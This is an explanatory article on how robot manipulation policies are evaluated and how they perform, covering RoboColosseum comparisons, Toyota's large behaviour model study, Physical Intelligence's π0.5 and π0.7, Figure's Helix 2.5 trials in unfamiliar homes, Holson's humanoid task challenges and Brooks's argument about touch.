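Equal abilities give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. But the model assumes the same conditions for every comparison, and a task far too hard for both policies provides little information about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for how hard a task is and how well it suits each policy. As a check, they ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 runs in total. The pairwise comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from these runs than conventional testing did.

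In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to four types of robot and 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes and factories. In September and October 2026 they ran 5,699 comparisons of eight systems, none of them trained for the particular task. MolmoAct2 ranked above the other vision-language-action models in all six categories of task, but completed only 6% to 13% of its attempts. No system exceeded 13% in any category. Across all systems, the success rate was 31% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10.

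Three of the eight systems were general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot models, the general-purpose models got further with the task 394 times and less far 265 times. The low success rates are therefore not just a weakness of models trained on robot data.

Scores were far higher when training matched the test. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks, with the same robot and in the same place as the test, and fine-tuned each robot model on them. The best model for each robot averaged 82% on a small, cheap arm, 84% on a research arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. No model completed any task on a walking humanoid. Familiarity probably explains much of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it because the two sets of tasks differed in difficulty.

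Even these fine-tuned skills were uneven. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, never opened the drawer but put the marker in its holder 22 times.

### How to run a fair test

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) is a good example of how to test robots. A large behaviour model is a policy trained on many tasks, and the team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of recordings. They tested whether fine-tuning such a model on a new task works better than training a policy on that task from scratch. They ran 1,800 trials on physical robots, on tasks such as coring an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, and many more trials in simulation.

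The researchers tested the policies on tasks that were not in the original training, and repeated some tests under deliberately changed conditions. On the physical robots, they ran every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next, so that changing afternoon light would not favour one policy. Between runs, the evaluator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Evaluators never knew which policy was running, because someone hoping for a particular result might place the mug in an easier position or wait longer before calling a run a failure.

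Researchers also need to define success before testing. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) points out that two tests with the same description can give different results if they allow different margins of error or check for success at different moments. In RoboColosseum, MolmoAct2 at least almost closed a laptop in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven, so its success rate is 96% if almost closing the laptop counts and 28% if it doesn't. The Toyota team gave evaluators a list of yes-or-no questions for each task, and other staff rechecked about a quarter of the runs. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of the rechecked runs.

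### How many trials are enough?

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, write that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in nine trials out of ten. To find the lowest true success rate p that fits this result, look for the p at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

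10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.555.

At the highest plausible success rate, p, ten trials would produce nine or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 and p ≈ 0.997. Nine successes in ten trials is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 45 successes in 50 trials, the range narrows to 78–97%.

Comparisons are just as uncertain. Two equally good policies, each tested ten times, would differ by three or more successes about 30% of the time, so nine successes against six is weak evidence that the first policy is better.

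A perfect record over a few trials is also compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. LingBot-VLA v2's 25 successes in 25 drawer trials therefore show only that its failure rate is probably below about 12%. To show that a robot handles at least 99% of items correctly, as in the table-clearing example, a tester would need about 300 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of items and tables in the test.

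The Toyota team ran 50 trials on physical robots and 200 in simulation for each combination of task, policy and conditions. Running that many trials is expensive. Liao and colleagues ran 2,331 physical trials with different object positions, table heights and camera viewpoints, and found that a program that picks the most informative conditions to test next could typically save 20 to 40 trials out of 100.

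### What the Toyota study found

The fine-tuned large behaviour models did better overall than the policies trained from scratch, especially when conditions changed. Of 16 simulated tasks from the original training, they were clearly better on three under ordinary conditions and on ten under altered ones. They also needed less data. At setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a policy trained from scratch on all of them.

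The Toyota team also reported weaker results. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never left its starting position. Without fine-tuning, the large model was no better overall than policies trained from scratch, even on tasks it had already seen, and on physical robots under ordinary conditions it was worse. After the tests, the team found a mistake in how they had scaled the training data, which may have hurt this model's performance.

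The team aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, so the success rates are a poor measure of how useful the robots would be. The comparisons are more informative, and they suggest that broad training reduces the number of new demonstrations a task needs but does not eliminate them. A factory that repeats a few tasks for years could record those demonstrations once, but a cleaning robot that goes to a different house every day would have to work without them.

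## Household chores in homes the robot has never seen

Three models released in 2025 and 2026 could do some chores in homes where nobody had collected training data. In the largest test, humanoid robots in 30 such homes succeeded in 56% of their attempts to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. That success rate would be too low for a paid cleaner, but a comparison policy without the same broad training managed only 8%.

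### From camera image to motor command

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes the first of these models, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Suppose someone asks the robot to clean a bedroom. The vision-language-action model then works in a loop:

1. Cameras on the robot take pictures. The model turns them into lists of numbers that it can process together with the words of the request.
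2. The model writes down the next step as text, such as "pick up the pillow".
3. A smaller attached network, the action expert, uses that step, the pictures and the angles of the joints to produce 50 successive joint commands, enough for one second of movement.
4. A conventional controller drives the motors to follow the commands, and the loop starts again.

Writing the step down lets the model use what it learned from the web about how people keep house, for example that dirty clothes belong in the laundry basket.

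The action expert can't just output the average of the demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a lamp and half round the right, the average movement would hit the lamp. Physical Intelligence avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the computer takes a demonstrated movement A and an equally long list of random numbers ε, and mixes them in some proportion s between 0 and 1:

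A_s = sA + (1 − s)ε.

The network receives this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the random numbers to the demonstration. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from random numbers and shifts them a little at a time in the direction it predicts. The company's April 2026 model, described in *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, uses five such shifts. Depending on the starting numbers, the arm goes left or right of the lamp, but seldom into it.

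### How many homes a robot has to see

π0.5 learned from several kinds of data at once:

- about 400 hours of recordings from the same kind of mobile robot that the company used in its tests
- recordings from stationary robots in many other homes
- recordings from other types of robot, which the company had collected for π0
- pictures from the web with captions, questions or labelled objects
- examples that pair a picture with a sensible next step, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore

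In one test, the robot had to put unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer when given their names. The full model succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a version trained without web data, 49% for one without data from the other types of robot, and 31% for one without data from the stationary robots.

The mobile robot performed steadily better in new homes as its training data covered more places. With about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. This suggests that once a robot has seen enough homes, an unfamiliar home is no longer its main problem. The data amounted to roughly four hours of recording per place, which a company can afford to collect. π0.5 still made frequent mistakes, both in choosing steps and in carrying them out. Its scores also count partial progress on a chore, such as the share of objects put in the right place,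 so they don't show how often the robot finished a room.

### Learning from bad recordings

Robot companies accumulate many poor recordings, including clumsy demonstrations and failed trials of older models. Developers often throw these away because a policy that imitates them learns the mistakes too. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each one with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the moments when the robot made a mistake. During tests, they always prompted the model for quality 5, no mistakes, and a pace that only about 15% of the recordings of that task had beaten.

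The team tested whether the labels helped by training eight versions of the model on laundry data. They used the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or all of them, each with and without labels. As worse recordings were added, the robot kept improving with labels but could get worse without them.

Prompts for π0.7 can also include subgoal images, which are pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later. A picture can show how the gripper should hold the handle, which an instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. A second network, adapted from an image generator called BAGEL, draws new pictures whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. The policy has to find a movement that leads from the current view to the drawn one. BAGEL was trained on a huge number of web images, so it can draw plausible pictures of things the robot has never done.

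The pictures mattered most when an instruction went against the training data. The company had recorded robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back, and π0.7 needed the pictures to move it back. It could also put rubbish in the dish tub and dishes in the rubbish bin when told to, which the company's earlier models struggled to do. Most policies in the LIBERO tests failed when given an unfamiliar instruction in a familiar scene, so this is progress on a known weakness, though the team tested only two such tasks.

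The team also took π0.7 to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in a row, for jobs such as putting things away and wiping up spills. It followed many more of them than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. The score is the share of instructions followed, which is an easier standard than completing whole scenarios. A robot with a 90% chance of following each instruction would complete five in a row only 59% of the time.

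### Coaching a robot through a new appliance

Ai and colleagues then tried chores for which they had no robot recordings. With a simple prompt, π0.7 did some short ones, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth. Variety in the training data helped, as removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance much more than removing a random 20%.

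Longer chores needed a lot of human help at first. Just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, according to the team, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. A person had to plan the steps and tell the robot to grasp the handle with its left hand, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato with its right hand, put it in, and close the fryer.

The team used the recorded instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. Afterwards π0.7 could load and unload the air fryer and toast a bagel without a coach, about as well as it had with one. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms, which could make new chores much easier to teach, since far more people can talk a robot through a chore than can control its arms precisely. Somebody still has to teach each chore, though, and the appliances were not completely new to the model,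 because similar ones appeared in its training videos of people and in datasets from other groups.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

In another experiment, π0.7 had to fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, though it had never trained on laundry recordings from them. The company had recorded operators folding laundry with a pair of robot arms that were shorter and much lighter. Those operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

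Ten expert teleoperators, with an average of 375 hours of experience on other robots, also tried to fold shirts with the UR5e arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80%, although the operators completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9% against 85.6%).

This is strong evidence that a skill can transfer to a new body, which would let companies record demonstrations on cheap robots and use them on expensive ones. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person, because the operators were controlling unfamiliar machinery remotely. They would probably have improved with practice, and with their own hands they would presumably have folded nearly every shirt.

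### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026 the humanoid robot company Figure announced its Helix 2.5 model. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The previous model, Helix 02, had learned from data collected in the places where it would work.

A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), explains the limits of the claim. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were not in the data it used to teach the chores. However, the robot had already learned the chores in other places. Figure fine-tuned the model separately for each of the three chores and did not change the resulting policies between homes.

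Figure ran 140 trials of each chore. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished everything, and any safety intervention by a person made it a failure. The robot had time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. The comparison policy had the same design and trained on the same chore data, but not on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Success rate without Index | Success rate with Index |
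|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying up | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 5% (7 of 140) | 40% (56 of 140) |
| Towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 9% (12 of 140) | 62% (87 of 140) |
| Bed | Place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet, and spread the duvet out | 11% (16 of 140) | 67% (94 of 140) |
| All three | | 8% (35 of 420) | 56% (237 of 420) |

The text of Figure's announcement gives the comparison as 9%, but its own counts come to 8.3%.

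With this many trials, chance can't explain the difference between the two policies. The choice of homes raises more doubt, because Figure rented them itself and lived-in homes may be more cluttered. A reporter for the Chinese technology site GeekPark (极客公园) thought the video still looked like 30 well-lit show homes (*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026).

Figure also ran the trials itself. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the evaluators weren't told which policy was running. They could probably guess, though, because one policy succeeded seven times as often as the other.

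Figure posted about four hours of video, so outsiders can watch some of the runs. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (智东西, 2026) describes a clip in which the robot took over five minutes to fold four towels. If that pace is typical, the 87 successful towel trials alone lasted more than seven hours, so the video can't include every trial. A stronger test would let an outside group choose the homes and score complete recordings.

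### What video of people can teach

Index consists of videos of everyday activities that people film and upload for pay. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 16 million videos and $15 million in payments, or less than a dollar per video. People were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, which is 4.9 years of video every day. At that rate, Figure would need about 56 years to collect the 100,000 years in Goldberg's estimate of the data gap.

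A video contains no motor commands, so developers have to work out how the person moved and map that to the robot's joints. This should be easier with a humanoid, which has roughly the same shape as a person. Moving around a room needs less precision than using fingers, and Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier version of Helix learned to navigate cluttered spaces using only videos of people.

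Chinese coverage of Helix 2.5 adds that none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index training data. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* takes this to mean that the model learned from a wide range of behaviour instead of repeatedly practising the test chores. That is probably right, but 1.9% of such a large dataset is still a lot. One day's uploads come to about 43,000 hours, and 1.9% of that is over 800 hours, twice as much as all the mobile-robot data used to train π0.5.

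The comparison also leaves out a policy that starts from a network already trained on images and text, as most vision-language-action models do, including π0.5 and Helix 02. Figure's other policy started from random numbers, so the result shows that pretraining on videos of people is much better than no pretraining, but not how it compares with the usual kind.

Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the previous one. With every doubling, the models predicted the robot's next movement more accurately. The first three results predicted the fourth with an error of 0.54% of the total improvement. Figure calls this a scaling law, after the regular improvement that language models show as they grow.

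The law covers only prediction errors. Better predictions should lead to more finished chores, but the curve doesn't show how much more video would raise the success rate from 56% to 90%. Figure is betting heavily that the improvement will continue. 极客公园 reports that the company has initially committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

### Is 56% generalisation?

Two of Figure's competitors criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who helped develop ACT and now runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning cannot generalise, because a system that generalises should work every time in a new place.

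Zhao is right about usefulness. Ensslen's definition mixes up the difficulty of the chores with the unfamiliarity of the home, since a robot that fails at 44% of chores in a strange home might fail just as often in a familiar one. To measure generalisation, Figure would have to compare the same policy in both kinds of home. Its closest comparison is between Helix 2.5 and Helix 02. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had in a single place where it had trained, with half as much chore data. This is only suggestive because the models differ, but it agrees with the π0.5 result. Both suggest that many failures happen because the chores are hard, not because the homes are unfamiliar.

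Sunday reports a much higher success rate on a shorter task, with its ACT-2 model folding 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). The two companies' rates are not directly comparable, because each Sunday trial was a single garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all away.

### Why long chores are hard

As with clearing a table, if a robot succeeds at each step independently with probability p and can't recover from a failure, it completes all n steps of a chore with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step chore only 61% of the time. Conversely, a robot that completes ten equally difficult steps 56% of the time has a success rate of about 94% per step.

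Applying the same arithmetic to Figure's chores reverses their order. Tidying up had the lowest success rate, 40%, but it involved about 14 toys, so the implied rate per toy is 0.40^(1/14), or 94%. The implied rate is 89% for each of the four towels and about 91% for each pillow or duvet corner. The robot was probably better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, but it had more toys to pick up than towels to fold.

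Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, wonders whether the robot could reach a 95% success rate within a few months. For the toys, that would mean cutting the failure rate per toy from about 6% to less than 0.4%, a roughly 17-fold reduction.

Robots with very different levels of reliability can each produce a video of one long success. In early 2026 Figure showed Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher, which Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes as a continuous four-minute task without human intervention. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* counts 61 actions and notes that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 61 about 54% of the time. At 95%, it would need about 23 attempts on average to produce one such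 video. The Helix 2.5 result is much more informative because Figure published the failures.

In practice, a robot can recover from some failures, and one failure can change the odds of another. Suppose a robot puts a toy in the basket on its first try 94% of the time. If failures are independent and it can't retry, it has a 42% chance of putting away all 14 toys. If it notices half of its failures and can retry once after each of those, that chance rises to 64%. Helix 2.5 recovers from some mistakes. According to 智东西, it missed the last toy in the video, then changed its angle and tried again. It could also step back to get a better position, or walk round to the other side of a bed.

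A second try helps less when the cause of the first failure remains. If a policy gets the position of a shiny toy wrong, it may reach for the same wrong spot until time runs out. 极客公园 calls this a typical weakness of vision-language-action models, which may keep repeating a movement instead of identifying why it failed. A toy that rolls under a sofa is worse, because the robot may have no way to reach it.

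Failures may also cluster in particular homes. Suppose a robot handles each toy correctly 99% of the time in half of all homes, and 88% of the time in the other half. It would clear all 14 toys 87% of the time in the easy homes and 17% in the hard ones. The average is 52%, which is far from the rate in either group, so a buyer would want to know which kind of home they had.

Figure reports that its robot succeeded at least once in all 30 homes, but the robot could still have failed most of its trials in some of them. Each home had 14 trials on average, so even a robot with a 20% chance of success per trial would succeed at least once in 96% of homes. Results for each home would be more useful to a buyer than the overall success rate.

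### Robots sold for the home

Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* describes Figure as trying to make a consumer robot work before selling one. Its competitor 1X took orders earlier, offering a humanoid called NEO from October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planning to start deliveries in 2026.

1X relied on teleoperation for chores that NEO hadn't learned. The owner could book a session in which a 1X employee controlled the robot remotely, and the recording would help train it. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO before it went on sale, a person controlled everything it did.

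The amount of human time needed for each hour of housework is therefore a better measure of what AI can do in homes than the number of robots there. If a robot needs remote control for a quarter of its working time, one operator can look after four robots at most, and fewer if several need help at once. If it needs remote control all the time, a person is still doing the housework from another building. With remote control, the owner also has to accept that a stranger can look around the house through the robot's cameras.

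## Everyday tasks that need skilled hands

The companies that tested robots in unfamiliar homes chose the chores themselves, but in September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged them with fifteen tasks of his own in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He thought the tasks would require new methods. Within four months Physical Intelligence's robots had done ten of them with pincer grippers and no sense of touch. But the robots failed almost half the time, and they took at least four times as long as a person on nearly all the tasks.

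### Holson's first fifteen tasks

Holson set three tasks in each of five categories and filmed himself doing them. Rodney Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that any eight-year-old can do all of them.

| Category | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door and go through it |
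| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Fix a dress shirt's inside-out sleeve, hang the shirt up and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
| Fingertips | Roll up a pair of socks | Pick up dog mess with a bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

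Holson started from what robots lacked. Engineers were mostly training them on hundreds of recordings of one short activity. The robots had no good way to sense force at the wrist, little control over separate fingers and no sense of touch, and he guessed that they were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres. None of this matters much for folding a towel, because a robot can pinch the cloth, pull it and see how it lies. Using a key is much harder because the robot has to turn it round in its grip, line it up with the lock and twist, without putting the keys down.

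To win a medal, a team had to send Holson an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October 2025 with a robot that went through the round-knobbed door in 18 seconds.

A company that chooses its own tasks can pick ones that suit its gripper. It can also try twenty and publish videos of only the best five. When an outsider has published the list of tasks, anyone can see which ones are missing from a company's videos. Holson also looked for tasks that current robots would fail at, so a success is more informative than one on a task the developers expected to manage. However, his rules reward a single success, which even an unreliable robot can achieve eventually.

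### Physical Intelligence's attempt

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for each task, using less than nine hours of data for most of them. Understanding AI reports that the sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recording.

The robots did three gold tasks (the pull door, the key and the pan), four silver ones (the sock, the sandwich, the dog bag and the peanut butter on the gripper) and three bronze ones (the T-shirt, the window and the counter). The gripper could not peel an orange, so the company gave the robot a metal tool. This broke the rules, and the company did not count the task as a success. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11 tasks instead of 10, presumably because it includes the orange.

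The company adapted some other tasks. The robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into its hand. Some robots were fixed in place, although Holson had been thinking of mobile ones. The company did not attempt the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and made 72% progress. If a success counts as 100% progress, the failed attempts got an average of about 42% of the way. The comparison model without robot pretraining averaged 9% progress, so a few hours of demonstrations were not enough by themselves.

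The robots' speed matters as much as their success rate. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a robot with a 52% success rate would finish about 5% to 13% as many tasks per hour as a person. The company could probably have made the robots faster and more reliable with its reinforcement learning methods, which it had not used here.

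Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators", and he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. He still sees reliability and safety as the main obstacles. He said the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data.

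### The harder list

In January 2026, Holson set another fifteen tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Several need speed, which none of the first set did. The robot has to catch a thrown egg, hammer in a nail and throw a yo-yo. Other tasks need fine control of something already in the hand, such as sorting five playing cards while holding them, or turning to page 67 of a paperback. To take out the rubbish, the robot has to carry the bag through a door, down some steps and through a gate, then pull the outdoor bin to the kerb. Perhaps the hardest task is putting a cover on a duvet, for which the robot is allowed 46 minutes, ten times as long as Holson took.

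Some readers complained that the cleaning robots in the first set of tasks had only waved a sponge around, so the new list includes a large ketchup spill that must be cleaned up without leaving any residue. Holson also dropped the rule against sped-up videos, joking that it was impossible to make robot companies follow it.

Understanding AI's reporter knew of no announced solution to any of these tasks in early September 2026, and Holson's post lists no winners. Some robots have come close to completing individual tasks. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* describes two humanoids lifting and smoothing a duvet together, each using its own cameras to infer what the other was doing. Holson's bed-making task also requires a top sheet, a bottom sheet and decorative pillows. Hammering still seems difficult. Humanoids struggled with it at the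 Beijing games in August, according to Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

The Beijing games also included a household event that outsiders set and scored. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that 38 teams entered. Their robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry in an apartment. Partway through, a voice told the robot to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume its work. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items, and if a person intervened even once, the whole run got only the half credit given for remote control. The interruption makes this event more like a job than any of Holson's tasks, because the robot has to remember where it left off.

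### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks published his essay in the same month as Holson's first list, and he relied on Holson's account of what robots lacked. He was mainly criticising companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to teach humanoids from video of people at work. He also has a stake in the question, since his own company builds wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids. His argument has four steps:

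1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
2. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a form that preserves what matters.
3. Nobody has developed a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch.
4. Training on video, or on teleoperation with very little feeling, will therefore not produce human dexterity.

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles as she turns it round, and takes four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, and the muscles and tendons also sense force.

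The numbed woman did eventually light the match, though, and she would have passed under Holson's rule, which allows ten times the normal time. She could still feel forces through her muscles, but Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensing. Holson told Scientific American that they estimate force visually, using cameras on their wrists. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the cameras show the knife bending and the bread squashing. Holson had expected spreading and window cleaning to need force feedback, and keys and socks to need hands with many fingers, but Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as saying, "I was wrong on all those counts".

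The people who recorded the demonstrations presumably relied on sight too, since the robots had no force readings to send them. So people can do these tasks through a pincer gripper with little or no sense of touch, and a network can learn to copy them about half the time. This is strong evidence that such tasks don't require touch.

It is weaker evidence about dexterity in general. A camera can't see a key at the bottom of a pocket, and a hard object in a firm grip may show no visible change before it slips. The robots are also slow and fumbling, like the woman with numb fingers, although too little training data could have the same effect. Training one robot on one task, with and without touch readings, would help show whether the cause is a lack of touch or too little data.

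Brooks supports his second step with three cases. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split each frame into frequency bands. These techniques came from telephone engineers, who had already worked out what a listener needs to hear. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and learn to recognise a pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Researchers based this design on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into about 50,000 kinds of token and turn each kind into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar tokens.

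Engineers prepared the data in all three cases, but it is less clear how much of that preparation was necessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many newer image networks, including the one in MolmoBot, have dropped the design that Brooks describes and learn much of the same structure from examples. They still cut each picture into patches and track each patch's position, so engineers have reduced the preparation but not eliminated it.

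The third step is close to true. Touch has no equivalent of a sound recording or a photograph, and touch sensors are still expensive and delicate. But researchers have begun to collect the data. Brooks himself praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, which attaches a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. As the wearer handles objects with the robot hand, its sensors record what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints.

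Companies are adding touch too. Figure's Helix 02 has touch sensors as well as cameras in its palms, according to Robots and Startups. *Introducing Instinct* (Lin and Sun, 2026) describes a system that the robotics company Dexterity has deployed to place items by feel. It reads forces at least 500 times a second and takes a median of 4.55 seconds per placement. This is the company's own account of a single skill, but it suggests that a robot can use touch at work without anything like a human hand's receptors. A robot can also learn from its own sensors as it practises, so it may not need recordings of what people feel. Sharing touch data between robots may be difficult, because touch sensors differ much more from one robot hand to another than cameras do.

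Physical Intelligence has used reinforcement learning to make a robot perform better than the people teleoperating it, which Brooks, agreeing with Holson, had said could never happen. Element's *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans* reports that half of the robot's attempts at plugging in a network cable were faster than the best teleoperated trial. When lining up a screwdriver, it improved from 1.7 successes in ten minutes to 14. The full training took about two hours. The comparison is with people working through a robot, who are much slower than people using their own hands.

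Video has also proved more useful than Brooks expected. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as its models are scaled up, they begin to transfer what they learn from videos of people to robot tasks, and video accounted for most of Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes. Neither result involved finger work as delicate as lighting a match.

Brooks had illustrated the problem with two of Holson's tasks, hanging up the dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Robots have now cleaned off the peanut butter but have not hung up the shirt. It is too early to judge his broader forecast that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Nobody has yet shown a robot that does many such tasks with a person's speed and reliability, with or without a sense of touch.

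### Hands or software?

People who build robots disagree about what is holding robots back. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence blame a lack of intelligence, not hardware. Hausman's company sells the software, so he has a commercial interest in that answer. The founders of Kyber Labs told Koetsier that the bottleneck is dexterity. One of Koetsier's guests said that no robot hands were doing routine work, and that the best ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and "break all the time".

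Holson's tasks support both views. Physical Intelligence's robots learned by imitation, so a person had already done each of their tasks with the same gripper. The hardware was therefore good enough for those ten tasks, and most of the failures must come from the policy. No policy would have helped with the shirt or the orange, because the gripper was the wrong shape. An employer would therefore have to look at the particular job. Better software could greatly improve a robot that wipes counters, but one that reaches inside sleeves also needs a smaller hand.

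Brooks's other criticism is about software. Most policies go straight from what the robot senses to its next action, whereas he thinks people follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Newer models do plan to some extent. π0.5 writes down its next step before acting, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence added a memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes. But each step is about as large as picking up a pillow, and Brooks also had in mind the smaller finger movements involved.

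### Learning a task from one example

Eight hours of demonstrations is manageable for one task, but a cleaner or a cook does hundreds. In August 2026 two companies announced models that can attempt a new task after a single example. The example goes into the model's input along with the current camera images, and the network does not change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and chatbots do it too when a user gives them one question with its answer and then asks a similar one.

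Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet. Each demonstration was a 3-to-12-second recording of either a person using a pair of hand-held grippers or the robot itself. The model succeeded 59% of the time on average. When the company instead adjusted the network slightly, using ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, success rose to 83%.

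The model could also combine two demonstrations. After seeing one of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the model did both in a row, with connecting movements that appeared in neither. A version that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush used a banana the same way. Given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which none of its demonstrations had shown.

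Generalist did not train the model to learn from examples, and was surprised that it could. The company did not deliberately include the test tasks in the earlier training data, but that data covers almost 1.9 million scenes from homes, factories and other places, so it may well include similar activities. Generalist compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Its chief executive, Pete Florence, told Understanding AI that some changes remain difficult. For example, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox in a backpack with a zip might not cope with one with buckles.

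These success rates are also well below those the company gets by training at length on one task. After such training, it reports a success rate of at least 99% for its previous model, GEN-1. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) quotes the company calling this "production-level".

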